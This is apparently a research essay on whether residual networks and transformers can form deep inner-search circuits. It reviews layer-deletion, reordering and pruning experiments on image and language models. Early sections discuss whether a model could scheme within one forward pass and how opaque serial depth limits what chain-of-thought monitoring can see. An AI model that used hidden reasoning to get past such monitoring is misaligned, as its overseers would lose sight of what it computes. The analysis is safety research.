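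Unwritten planning also seems to grow with model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must already have chosen "accountant" to choose correctly between "a" and "an". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. This is compatible with the depth limit, since planning one word ahead may take few steps.

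Xu and colleagues found that larger models mainly got better at handling more branches, not longer ones. An optimizing circuit could use that breadth to compare candidates, because a network can score a hundred candidates in parallel in the same layers it would need to score one. Such a circuit can be wide and shallow, so a bias toward short, parallel circuits would not count against it and might even favor it.

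### The cost of running a search

A separate argument is that training does not select for inner search at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization* claims that search is a compressed policy, because a network that stores a criterion and a search procedure does not have to store the right response to every situation. The objection is that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce error, doesn't select for short programs. The shortest sorting program may be one that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, but it would be too slow to be useful. Training works within a fixed budget, with illustrative figures of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Each candidate that a network evaluates uses part of this budget, leaving less for better heuristics.

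In this argument, "search" means only a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. A thermostat reaches its target temperature without search, and the argument is compatible with a network likewise steering toward an outcome by comparing the present state with a desired one. Tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, are an exception, because there may be no method that takes less computation than search.

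The main reply is that efficient search rarely works through complete candidates. Someone planning a trip to the shops first finds a free hour, which rules out most plans, and then picks a shop near where they will be. They ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution to guide the rest of the search. This method, called problem relaxation, works for a wide range of goals, so a network could use one such procedure for many tasks and spread the resources it needs over all of them. The proponent of the cost argument was persuaded to give considerably more weight to the possibility that networks learn efficient inner search, but still thought that search which calls itself on subproblems would favor recurrent networks, which reuse their weights, over transformers.

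Other critics expect a trained network to fall between pure search and no search, learning many heuristics and running a small search guided by them. This would limit the computation needed and still qualify as an optimizing circuit, since the circuit would use a criterion to select among the candidates that the heuristics generate.

An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, makes a related point about loops. Optimization algorithms repeat the same cycle, which a programmer can write once and have the computer repeat. A standard transformer uses each weight matrix only once per forward pass at a given position, so to repeat a cycle ten times it needs ten copies in different layers, and search is no longer compact. The essay adds that gradient descent improves each weight "one at a time", with no mechanism for coordinating the copies.

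The point about copies is good, but the point about coordination is overstated. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once. It calculates each change as if the other weights stayed fixed, but it repeats this millions of times, so one layer can adapt to what another has already learned. A single extra cycle may also reduce the error by itself, in which case the copies can develop one at a time. The essay's author first thought an experimental result refuted the argument, then decided that the transformer was too simplified, and the kind of problem it was trained on too special, for the result to do so.

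The argument from copies also depends on the architecture. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so an extra cycle of search needs no extra weights. Pope's placement count would also need to be redone for such a network, because a serial circuit could run its six steps in six passes through the same few layers.

### Formation and influence

All of these arguments concern whether training will produce a deep optimizing circuit. The dilution claim concerns what such a circuit could do once it exists. The probability that a circuit of this kind decides a network's output is a product:

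P(decides) = P(forms) × P(decides, given that it has formed)

Pope's argument lowers the first factor. If the count were right and training followed it exactly, the 52-fold advantage in the 12-layer example would reduce even odds of a serial circuit to 1 to 52. The argument does not affect the second factor, because the number of other networks that training might have produced makes no difference to a network that already contains the circuit.

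Pope did not claim otherwise. But his citation of Veit and colleagues makes the two claims easy to merge, because their paper is also the source of the dilution argument. To get from "unlikely to form" to "weak if formed", one would need further premises:

- The circuit's write is small compared with the sum of the other writes, measured along the direction that separates the possible outputs.
- The other writes favor a different output on the inputs where the circuit is active, including unfamiliar ones.
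- Later layers do not amplify the write, or else they cancel it.
- Training does not enlarge the write of a circuit that proves useful.

None of these premises follows from a short-path bias, and the last is doubtful. A circuit that has almost no effect on the output receives almost no gradient, so training is unlikely to build or keep it. A circuit that did form is therefore less likely to be negligible, because it most likely changed the output on some training inputs enough to reduce the error. It might still be negligible if it is a by-product of something else, or if it is useful on so few inputs that its write stays small.

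The premise about later layers also fits badly with the placement count. Of the 924 placements of a six-step circuit in 12 layers, 462 put its last step in the last layer, with no later layer to respond to the write. For a three-step circuit, only 55 of 220 placements do. If all placements were equally likely, a deep circuit would usually finish late, leaving fewer layers to counteract its write through self-repair. Fewer layers could also amplify the write, so its own size would matter more.

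Whether the other writes oppose the circuit depends on the input, and we can't determine how often they do from arguments about which networks are common.

### Search spread over generated text

A language model can do more sequential computation than one forward pass allows, because it runs once for every token it writes and each run reads all the earlier tokens. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can pass information through 80,000 layers in sequence. It can propose a plan in one sentence, criticize it in the next and choose between it and an alternative later, so no single pass has to contain the whole search. The weights are the same on every pass, so the model can repeat a step across passes without the extra copy of the weights it would need to repeat that step within one pass.

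In the graph experiments, when Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the steps of tracing a branch, it solved problems of 20 steps, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how much of its coming text a model has already worked out by trying to predict upcoming tokens of its written reasoning from its internal state. For the next two tokens, the right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy fell for tokens further ahead, except on tasks with a regular, repetitive structure. A failed prediction doesn't prove that the information is absent, but the result suggests that models develop much of their reasoning as they write it.

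People who doubt that models can scheme within a single pass point out that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot multiply arbitrarily long numbers in one pass, even though training rewards correct multiplication far more directly than it rewards deception. Others reply that a deceiver needs only a short chain of reasoning, perhaps six steps, and that models already predict what a deceptive character will say next. Xu and colleagues found that six steps is near the limit of what current models can do on their task, which is consistent with either view. A model that can write down its reasoning does not have this limit.

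When a model spreads a search over text, a circuit with a weak influence on each pass can have a strong influence on the result. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of reasoning, with a 0.1% chance at each token of writing a word that commits it to a particular plan. The chance that it commits somewhere in the text is 18%. If a circuit adds 1.6 to the logit of that word on every pass, the chance per token rises to 0.5%, and the chance of committing somewhere rises to 63%. The circuit may never change the most likely token, so an experimenter who ablated it and checked only the top prediction might see no effect. The calculation assumes that the passes are independent and that one such word settles the plan, but weak influences can still add up if these assumptions hold only roughly.

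This reply has a limit, which is that people can read the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that AI systems should have high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something interpretable, such as written words. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate this for a standard transformer as

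depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream, S the length of the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The unit is one operation on two numbers. A model with 80 layers, a stream of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 6,900. Making the stream twice as wide adds only 320, while doubling the layers doubles the total.

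No open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues find that the figure has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly added depth by having models write more. The depth argument against hidden search therefore still has some force for ordinary transformers, but it would lose much of that force if models began to pass internal vectors instead of words from one step to the next. The opaque depth would then be the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of steps. For the model above, 1,000 such steps would bring it to almost 7 million.

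The measure does not guarantee that written reasoning is honest or legible. Reinforcement learning can make the text harder to follow without changing the opaque depth, and Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave this effect out so that developers can calculate the figure before training. They note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has substantially less monitorable written reasoning than its predecessors, for reasons that remain unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models.

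## Image networks with layers deleted, reordered or rewired

The idea that no single part of a residual network matters much comes from experiments on image classifiers. Veit and colleagues trained ordinary residual networks, removed or rearranged some of their blocks, and measured how many more images the networks then misclassified. Other experimenters changed the connections or the training procedure instead, which helps explain why the networks tolerate damage.

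### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, trained to classify the small images of CIFAR-10, and a 200-layer one with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections. They made all its layers equally wide so that they could remove any one and still connect the rest. They did nothing during training to prepare the networks for missing parts.

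Deleting a block means removing what it adds to the stream, so the stream passes on unchanged. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced accuracy to chance (10% on CIFAR-10). In the residual network, deletion had a noticeable effect only at the few blocks that lower the image's resolution, and that effect was modest. The ImageNet results were similar, though the blocks that change resolution tended to matter more than on CIFAR-10.

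When Veit and colleagues deleted several random blocks at once, the error rose smoothly with the number of blocks. It was about 20% after ten deletions, and by twenty, performance had dropped severely. They describe the loss up to ten deletions as slight, which seems generous, since the intact network gets about 6% of images wrong and the network with ten blocks deleted gets more than three times as many wrong.

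They also swapped random pairs of blocks, leaving out those that change resolution. After a swap, a block can receive a stream unlike any in its training, with later corrections already added and earlier ones missing. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. An ensemble also gets gradually worse as it loses members, and this similarity is the main evidence for interpreting residual networks as ensembles.

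### Which paths survive a deletion

Deleting ten blocks leaves only one path in 1,024 open. Veit and colleagues point out that the long paths suffer most. A path of length x survives d deletions only if it skips all the deleted blocks, so in a network of n blocks the share of such paths that survive is

C(n−d, x) / C(n, x)

For 54 blocks this gives:

| Path length | After 1 deletion | After 10 deletions | After 20 deletions |
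|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.55% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | below 0.001% |

If short paths carry most of what the network computes, the formula explains why a few deletions do little harm, but it explains the result for ten deletions less well. Veit and colleagues say that many of the important paths, those of 5 to 17 blocks, are still open then, but two thirds of the shortest of them and over 98% of the longest have closed. An ordinary ensemble can lose 90% of its members and still predict well, because the average of the rest stays close to the original average. A residual network adds its paths up, so it should lose much of the total unless the surviving paths are the ones that matter.

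### Gradient along single paths

The range of 5 to 17 blocks comes from a separate measurement on the trained 54-block network. To sample a path of length k, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through the whole network, then picked k blocks at random for the backward pass. They sent the gradient only through the functions of those blocks and only along the skip connections of the others, and recorded its size at the input. They did this 1,000 times for each length and found that the size fell roughly exponentially with k. They then multiplied the size by the number of paths of each length to get the total gradient from that length. Paths of 5 to 17 blocks supplied almost all of the gradient, though they make up only 0.45% of all paths.

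Multiplying the number of paths by the gradient along each one assumes that the gradients point the same way. If each block shrinks the gradient fourfold, the total C(54, k)/4ᵏ is largest at lengths 10 and 11. If the gradients pointed in random directions, their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of paths, and the total would be largest at length 3. Short paths dominate in both cases, but the exact range of lengths differs.

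A second limit, more important for the question of influence, is that the measurement does not show that the short paths alone would give the right answers. The gradient along a short path depends on the state of each block it passes through, and the complete forward pass produced that state. The measurement therefore shows how the training signal travels through a network in which every block is running.

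Veit and colleagues addressed part of this by training a new network on 23 randomly chosen blocks per batch. No path in a batch could be longer than 23 blocks, and about 99% of paths were 5 to 17 blocks long. The network reached an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for one trained with all its blocks, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that training on CIFAR-10 doesn't require long paths. But the trained network used all 54 blocks on the test images, so its predictions could still depend on long paths.

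If a circuit needs five particular blocks, all five are present in only 1.1% of batches, so this kind of training gives the circuit very little chance to develop. The error still didn't rise, which suggests that sorting small images into ten classes doesn't require circuits that depend on several particular blocks. A task that did require them might give a different result.

### Smooth damage without independence

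Smooth degradation does not prove that the paths are independent. Consider a hypothetical 54-block network with six pairs of blocks in which each block backs up the other, while the remaining blocks do nothing. Deleting any one block would have no effect, but deleting both blocks of a pair would reduce the network to guessing. After ten random deletions, the chance of having lost at least one whole pair would be about 18%, and the average error would be about 21%, close to what Veit and colleagues measured. Each run would get either 6% or 90% of the images wrong, so the spread between runs would distinguish this network from an ensemble. A milder version, in which losing a pair only reduces accuracy somewhat, would be harder to distinguish.

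Accuracy averaged over a whole test set can also hide a block that matters a great deal for a few images. Highway networks, an earlier design in which learned gates control how much of each feature is replaced, give a reason to expect this. On any single input most of their gates often stay nearly shut, but averaged over all inputs the gates are in regular use, so different inputs use different parts of the network. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) examines whether the blocks of standard residual networks similarly behave like "implicit soft experts", each active mainly on certain inputs.

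### Blocks that refine one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) offer a different explanation of the deletion results in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They point out that the ensemble reading does not explain how a block can keep working when the blocks before it change. They propose that all the blocks in a stage (the blocks between two changes of resolution) estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the later ones improve it. Deleting a block then gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same features, and swapping two blocks changes only the order of the corrections. In a VGG network, each layer computes a new kind of representation, so the layer after a deletion receives input it cannot use.

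Their formal version says that a feature's value after any block in the stage should be right on average:

E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

Here aᵢᵏ is the value of feature i after block k, Aᵢ is the value it is converging to, and E is the average over inputs. Subtracting the same condition for the previous block shows that the average write must be zero. Greff and colleagues tested the condition on a 50-layer ImageNet network with 5,000 images. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and the spread of the errors narrowed from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks seemed to underestimate the final values.

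This is a fairly weak test. Batch normalization already pushes the average write toward zero, as Greff and colleagues note. The true Aᵢ is also unknown, so the measurement needs a stand-in. If that is the stage's output, the error after block k is minus the sum of the remaining writes, and its spread will usually narrow as fewer writes remain, whatever the blocks compute.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made the refinement idea more exact. Let h be the stream before a block, F(h) the block's write and L the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the write is small, then

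L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

Training lowers the loss, so it favors writes that point against the gradient ∂L/∂h. Each block then does something like a step of gradient descent on the stream instead of the weights. In four networks trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine between write and gradient was negative for every block, and in the deeper networks it was more negative for later blocks. The effect is modest, though, with a cosine of about −0.1 for the last block of a 110-layer network, where −1 would mean exactly against the gradient. Most of that block's write went in directions that don't reduce the loss to first order.

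### Where the two readings differ

The ensemble and refinement readings both predict that a network will survive single deletions, degrade smoothly after several, and tolerate some reordering. They differ on whether some blocks should matter more than others. Every block lies on the same number of paths of each length, so counting paths gives no reason to expect a difference. On the refinement reading, some part of the network has to make the first estimate, and deleting it should do far more damage than deleting a block that corrects the estimate.

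Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this with networks that differed in how the stream changed between stages. The standard 110-layer network had convolutions (layers that combine neighboring pixels) on the main path between stages, which could build new representations outside the blocks. Two other networks had only one such layer, at the start. In those two, the first few blocks wrote vectors up to twice as large as the stream itself. Deleting the first block was catastrophic, but deleting most of the later blocks hardly mattered. No deletion had so drastic an effect in the standard network or in a wide one that also had the extra convolutions. This favors refinement over path counting and shows that a residual network can depend heavily on one block.

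The refinement reading also suggests that a block might be useful more than once. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of the trained 110-layer network 20 more times. The test set contained about 51 borderline images, for which a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the classification. Accuracy on these rose from 43% to 53%, or about five images. The loss fell slightly on the training images, from 0.0012 to 0.001, but rose on the test images. The ensemble reading does not predict even this small gain, since extra passes through one block create paths that training never used.

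These results required scaling down the block's writes, because otherwise the repeated block made the values in the stream explode. This experiment adds writes, whereas nearly all the others on these networks remove them. It shows that one block, applied repeatedly, can swamp the contributions of all the others, even if deleting it would barely change the accuracy.

If the later blocks performed the same operation, they should be able to share their weights. Sharing them with no other change made the network train badly, partly because activations exploded from the start. With separate normalization for each use of the shared weights, a 110-layer network reached an error of 6.62%. An ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights reached 6.99%, and the unshared 110-layer network, with three times as many, reached 6.13%. The later blocks therefore seem to perform similar but not identical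 operations.

Jastrzębski and colleagues think both readings explain part of the success of residual networks, and *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) still lists the ensemble reading among several explanations. But the two readings have different consequences for a single circuit. If blocks refine a shared estimate, a late block has little influence because its write is small and other blocks make similar corrections. If a late circuit wrote something large and unlike a correction, lying on the same number of paths would not by itself make its influence small.

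### Training with missing blocks

*Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) switches off a random set of blocks for each batch of training images, and the stream passes those blocks unchanged. The chance that a block stays on falls steadily from almost 1 for the first block to 0.5 for the last, because later blocks rely on the simple features that early ones extract. In a 54-block network, about 40 blocks are on at a time during training. At test time all of them run, but each block's write is multiplied by pᵢ, its chance of staying on during training.

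The one-number network from the earlier discussion of path weights shows what this multiplication does. Block i multiplies the stream by 1 + aᵢ when it is on and by 1 when it is off, so on average it multiplies it by 1 + pᵢaᵢ. The blocks switch off independently, so the average output over all 2ⁿ versions of the network is

(1 + p₁a₁)(1 + p₂a₂) … (1 + pₙaₙ) y₀

which is exactly what the rescaled network computes. For nonlinear blocks it is only an approximation. This procedure still comes closer to building a real ensemble than ordinary training does, although the members share weights. Huang and colleagues found that it cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 27.76% to 24.98%. On ImageNet it brought no gain, with errors of 21.78% before and 21.98% after.

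Veit and colleagues repeated their single-deletion test on a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more resilient than an ordinary one, mainly at the blocks that change resolution. They took this as a sign that ordinary networks already do not depend on individual blocks. But deleting one block harms an ordinary network so little that there is hardly any room for improvement. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained this way do become resilient to skipping layers after deployment, and uses this to save computation. One possible reason, suggested by Greff and colleagues, is that random dropping penalizes blocks for relying on one another. If they are right, the procedure changes how much blocks cooperate without changing the number of paths.

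### Changing the number of paths

Two later designs changed the connections themselves. In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) put several functions side by side in each block and added all their outputs to the block's input, to create more paths without making the network deeper. With the same number of weights, a 14-layer network of this kind reached an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, against a published 6.37% for a 110-layer residual network. They conclude that deep residual networks behave like ensembles of shallow ones.

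The path counts do not support this. Abdi and Nahavandi count 2ᵏⁿ paths for n blocks of k functions each, because they treat going through two functions of the same block as a separate path. But functions in one block all take the same input and can't feed one another. Veit and colleagues count paths by how often the input appears in the unrolled formula. Counted that way, each block has k + 1 routes (one function or none), which gives (k + 1)ⁿ paths.

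| Network | Blocks | Functions per block | Abdi and Nahavandi's count | Paths in the unrolled formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers | 54 | 1 | 2⁵⁴ | 18 quadrillion | 6.37% |
| 14 layers | 6 | 10 | 2⁶⁰ | 1.8 million | 6.42% |
| 8 layers | 3 | 23 | 2⁶⁹ | 13,824 | 7.37% |

By their own count, the network with the most paths did worst. By the other count, the 14-layer network matched the 110-layer one with about a ten-billionth of its paths. Accuracy does not follow the number of paths under either count. The match is less exact than it looks, since their 110-layer networks reached a median error of 6.02% over five runs in a second comparison. The experiment does show that a few blocks in sequence are enough for CIFAR-10 if they are wide. It included no deletions, and two networks with equal accuracy need not work the same way.

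The second design, proposed in *Auto-Compressing Networks* (Dorovatas, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2025), has far fewer paths than a residual network. Each layer reads only the layer before it, as in VGG, and also sends its output straight to the end, where the network adds up all the layers' outputs. With L layers there are only L + 1 paths, one of each length. The second layer of a 12-layer network receives its training signal along 11 paths, one of which runs directly from the output. In a residual network that direct path is one of 1,024. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that the stronger direct signal trains the early layers first, so the later ones have little left to do.

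They trained both designs as vision transformers (transformers that read an image as a sequence of patches) on ImageNet and read off a prediction after each layer. The new design reached its best accuracy after 6 of 12 layers, while the residual transformer needed all 12. In smaller networks on CIFAR-10, the new design used 8 layers to separate two classes, 10 for five classes and 12 for ten, while the residual version used its full depth every time. The new design took longer to train, with 700 passes through the ImageNet data against 300.

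Here the network with 13 paths had more redundant layers than the one with 4,096. This is a different kind of redundancy from that in the 2016 experiments, though, because Dorovatas and colleagues tested whether a network could stop early, not whether it could lose a layer in the middle. If a middle layer were removed from their design, the next layer would receive an unfamiliar input, much as in VGG. Most of the residual transformer's accuracy appeared only in the last two or three layers, which is also relevant to the question of influence. Some of this may be because the same classifier is applied to every layer, and earlier layers could hold the answer in a form it can't decode.

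### Wiring and training

The comparison with VGG shows that residual connections matter. When a block is deleted from a residual network, the next block still receives the rest of the sum, so the direct damage is limited to losing the deleted block's output. But the connections don't determine how large that output is. In the networks without extra convolutions, the first block's output became larger than the stream during training, and deleting that block harmed the networks despite the residual connection.

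The location of the spare blocks also varies among networks with the same kind of connection. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) deleted every possible run of consecutive blocks from vision transformers that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images. The models tolerated losing long runs early in the network and shorter runs near the end, but deletions that spanned the blocks in between did more damage. In language models, however, researchers more often find the spare layers in the middle and later parts. Successive states of the residual stream are similar partly because each state contains the whole sum before it, and Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, warn against reading this similarity as a sign that layers go unused.

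The skip connections thus make it possible for a network to work without some of its blocks, and training determines which blocks those are and how much performance drops when they are removed. The deletion experiments mostly used a task that a network with six wide blocks can learn almost as well as one with 54 blocks. A sharper test would train identical networks on two tasks, only one of which needs several blocks in sequence, and then delete the same blocks from both networks.

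## Language models with layers deleted, swapped or pruned

Language models tolerate deletions about as well as the image classifiers do, but they are least tolerant at the two ends of the network and on tasks that involve calculation. The weakness on calculation matters here because calculation, like search, takes steps that depend on one another. Experimenters usually count an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it as one layer, so deleting a layer from a language model removes two writes at every position.

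### Deleting and swapping single layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test of deleting layers from transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer almost imperceptibly raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn, swapped each pair of neighboring layers, and compared the predictions with the original model's on a million tokens of text. Without any retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. Deeper models lost less, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is partly because GPT-2's training randomly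 switched off units, which encourages redundancy, and partly because each GPT-2 layer has fewer weights.

Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, and the model spread its probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the network cannot read the residual stream. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful as deleting the first.

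Lad and colleagues attribute the tolerance of the middle layers partly to residual connections, which they think let training form ensembles of shallow subnetworks. But they also divide the network into four stages, which one would not predict from the number of paths. They think the first layers combine neighboring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features from context. From about halfway through, many neurons promote or suppress candidate tokens, so losing one neuron rarely matters. The last layer sharpens the result. They present these stages as a hypothesis and describe the boundaries between them as fuzzy.

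### Rearranging the middle of the network

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered runs of middle layers in Llama 2, mainly the 32-layer version, and in BERT, an older model that processes text but does not generate it. They did not change Llama 2's weights.

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on average performance |
|---|---|
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
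| Run them in reverse order | Gradual decline, milder than skipping |
| Run them in random order | Among the mildest |
| Give all of them the same input and average their outputs | Milder than skipping, worse than reversing |
| Do the same and feed the average back in, three times over | Among the mildest |
| Replace each of them with a copy of the center layer | Falls quickly to guessing |

Giving all the middle layers the same input comes close to a direct test of short paths. No middle layer can then build on another, so every path through two or more of them disappears. Performance still declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Much of what the middle layers do for the other tasks therefore doesn't seem to require them to run in a particular order.

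Feeding the average back in several times helped, and the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers involved. Sun and colleagues had expected some benefit because a layer may contribute only after another has prepared its input. A simpler explanation is that averaging the outputs of ten layers that read the same stream adds only a tenth of their sum, so the network would need about ten repeats to add the full amount. Both explanations could be right.

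Replacing a language model's middle layers with copies of one layer hurt performance far more than skipping them. The same layers are missing in both cases, so the extra damage must come from what the copies write to the residual stream, much as a repeated block made the stream of an image classifier explode. The copies only destroyed the model's performance and did not steer it toward a particular output, so this result does not show that a single layer can determine the output.

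### Pruning half the network

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many layers at once. They measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each run of layers, deleted the run with the smallest angle, and sometimes fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed at first, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers from Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. After fine-tuning, the error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no sudden change at those points.

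Their explanation differs from the ensemble reading. They note that any single term of the running sum could be neglected if the terms were numerous and independent, but they are not independent, because each layer's input depends on the outputs of earlier layers. Deletion should be safe only where the stream is changing slowly, so that the next layer receives nearly its usual input. The deeper layers generally met this condition, except the last one, so they advise against ever dropping it.

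Fine-tuning a pruned model to repair it lets the remaining layers take over some of what the deleted layers did. A model that does well after repair can manage without the deleted layers, but those layers may still have had a large effect in the original network. This is mostly not a problem for the MMLU result, which repair improved only modestly, but it matters more for text prediction, where repair recovered much of the lost performance.

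### Arithmetic and serial computation

In Gromov and colleagues' tests, any amount of pruning reduced accuracy on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues found that performance on GSM8K and ARC, a set of science exam questions, declined fastest under most of their changes. An example they examined suggested that the errors on GSM8K came from arithmetic mistakes. They conclude that some reasoning within a single pass depends on the order of the layers.

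A circuit with several sequential steps should be more fragile than one with a single step. Suppose an experimenter deletes ten random layers from an 80-layer model in which no circuit has a backup. A circuit that occupies one layer has an 87.5% chance of surviving, and one that occupies six layers has a 44% chance. If the experimenter deletes half the layers, the chances fall to 50% and 1.3%. A search that compares candidates over several layers would be among the first circuits to fail, while a large collection of one-step heuristics would lose members gradually. Scores on knowledge tests are therefore weak evidence of how well a network would work without part of a search. Single layers have more influence on tasks that need sequential steps than those scores suggest.

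However, the experiments do not isolate serial computation. A GSM8K answer is a worked solution many tokens long, whereas a multiple-choice question needs one choice. If a deletion caused an error that ruined the solution at only 1% of tokens, just 37% of 100-token solutions would avoid such an error, even if every step were shallow. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell quickly on ARC, which is multiple-choice. But Gromov and colleagues found that any pruning also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and that task hardly tests sequential reasoning. Deleting layers from the small transformers that learned to trace branches through a graph would be more informative, because those problems need a known number of steps and a one-token answer.

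### How much of their depth models use

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deep models combine results over many layers or just spread the same work over more layers. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. In the first half of the network, a layer's write was fairly large compared with the residual stream. The relative size dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Most layers in the first half wrote in a direction that partly erased what the stream held, while later layers strengthened it.

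They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's write changed:

‖write after skipping − normal write‖ / ‖normal write‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Skipping an early layer changed the writes of many later ones, and skipping a layer in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers mattered just as much as the early ones for the prediction of the current token. Csordás and colleagues infer that the late layers do important work largely independently of one another, mostly adjusting the probabilities of the next token.

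Skipping a layer in the second half of the model only at earlier positions in the text had almost no effect at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. A circuit in the late layers could therefore affect which token the model writes next but contribute little directly to its computation at later positions. It would influence the rest of the text mainly through that token.

Averages over layers can hide specific circuits, though. In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer. They found a few pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, in which the later layer depended strongly on the earlier one, and they compare these pairs to induction heads. An optimizing circuit might be another such exception in a network whose layers are otherwise mostly independent.

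They also tested whether models rely more on late layers for harder problems. For each problem, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later computation, so a higher score meant more reliance on late layers. The score did not rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to link, but the tests used only 20 examples per level. In another test, they tried to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the smaller one's computation over more layers.

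This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues, who inferred sequential reasoning from the damage to math performance. But the two results are compatible if a model uses the same sequence of steps for every problem. Deleting a layer would then interrupt the sequence, but a harder problem would not lengthen it.

The architecture doesn't rule out deeper computation either. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch on math problems, the models used more layers for later steps, most clearly in a model that reuses the same layers. Fine-tuning Llama mostly did not produce this effect, which suggests that ordinary pretraining is a likely cause of its absence.

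### Larger and reasoning-trained models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar tests to Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and to versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write long chains of reasoning. They defined a model's "effective depth" as the point where it appears to stop building features and start refining its prediction, and measured it in three ways. The first finds where writes change from erasing the stream to strengthening it. For the other two, they read off a prediction after each layer and found where it comes close to the final one, comparing either the whole distribution or the top five tokens. The table gives effective depth as a share of total depth on GSM8K, first for the standard instruction-following model and then for its reasoning-trained counterpart.

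| Model size | Writes start to strengthen the stream | Distribution near the final one | Top five tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75%, 61% | 82%, 7% | 86%, 86% |
| 7 billion | 75%, 61% | 93%, 89% | 96%, 93% |
| 14 billion | 69%, 65% | 88%, 83% | 96%, 94% |
| 32 billion | 73%, 67% | 92%, 88% | 95%, 92% |

Larger models did not use a clearly greater share of their layers, and neither did models trained on written reasoning. The share also stayed similar across tasks, from everyday scenes to competition math. Hu and colleagues think reasoning models do better because they can reason over longer text, which fits the observation that a search can spread over many passes through the model.

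The share of its depth that a model uses also depends on the measure. In the table, the 32-billion-parameter model uses 73% of its depth by one definition and 95% by another, and the 7% figure is almost certainly an artifact. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Their reasoning-trained models were existing models retrained on another model's text, so the results leave open whether long reinforcement learning changes how a network uses its depth.

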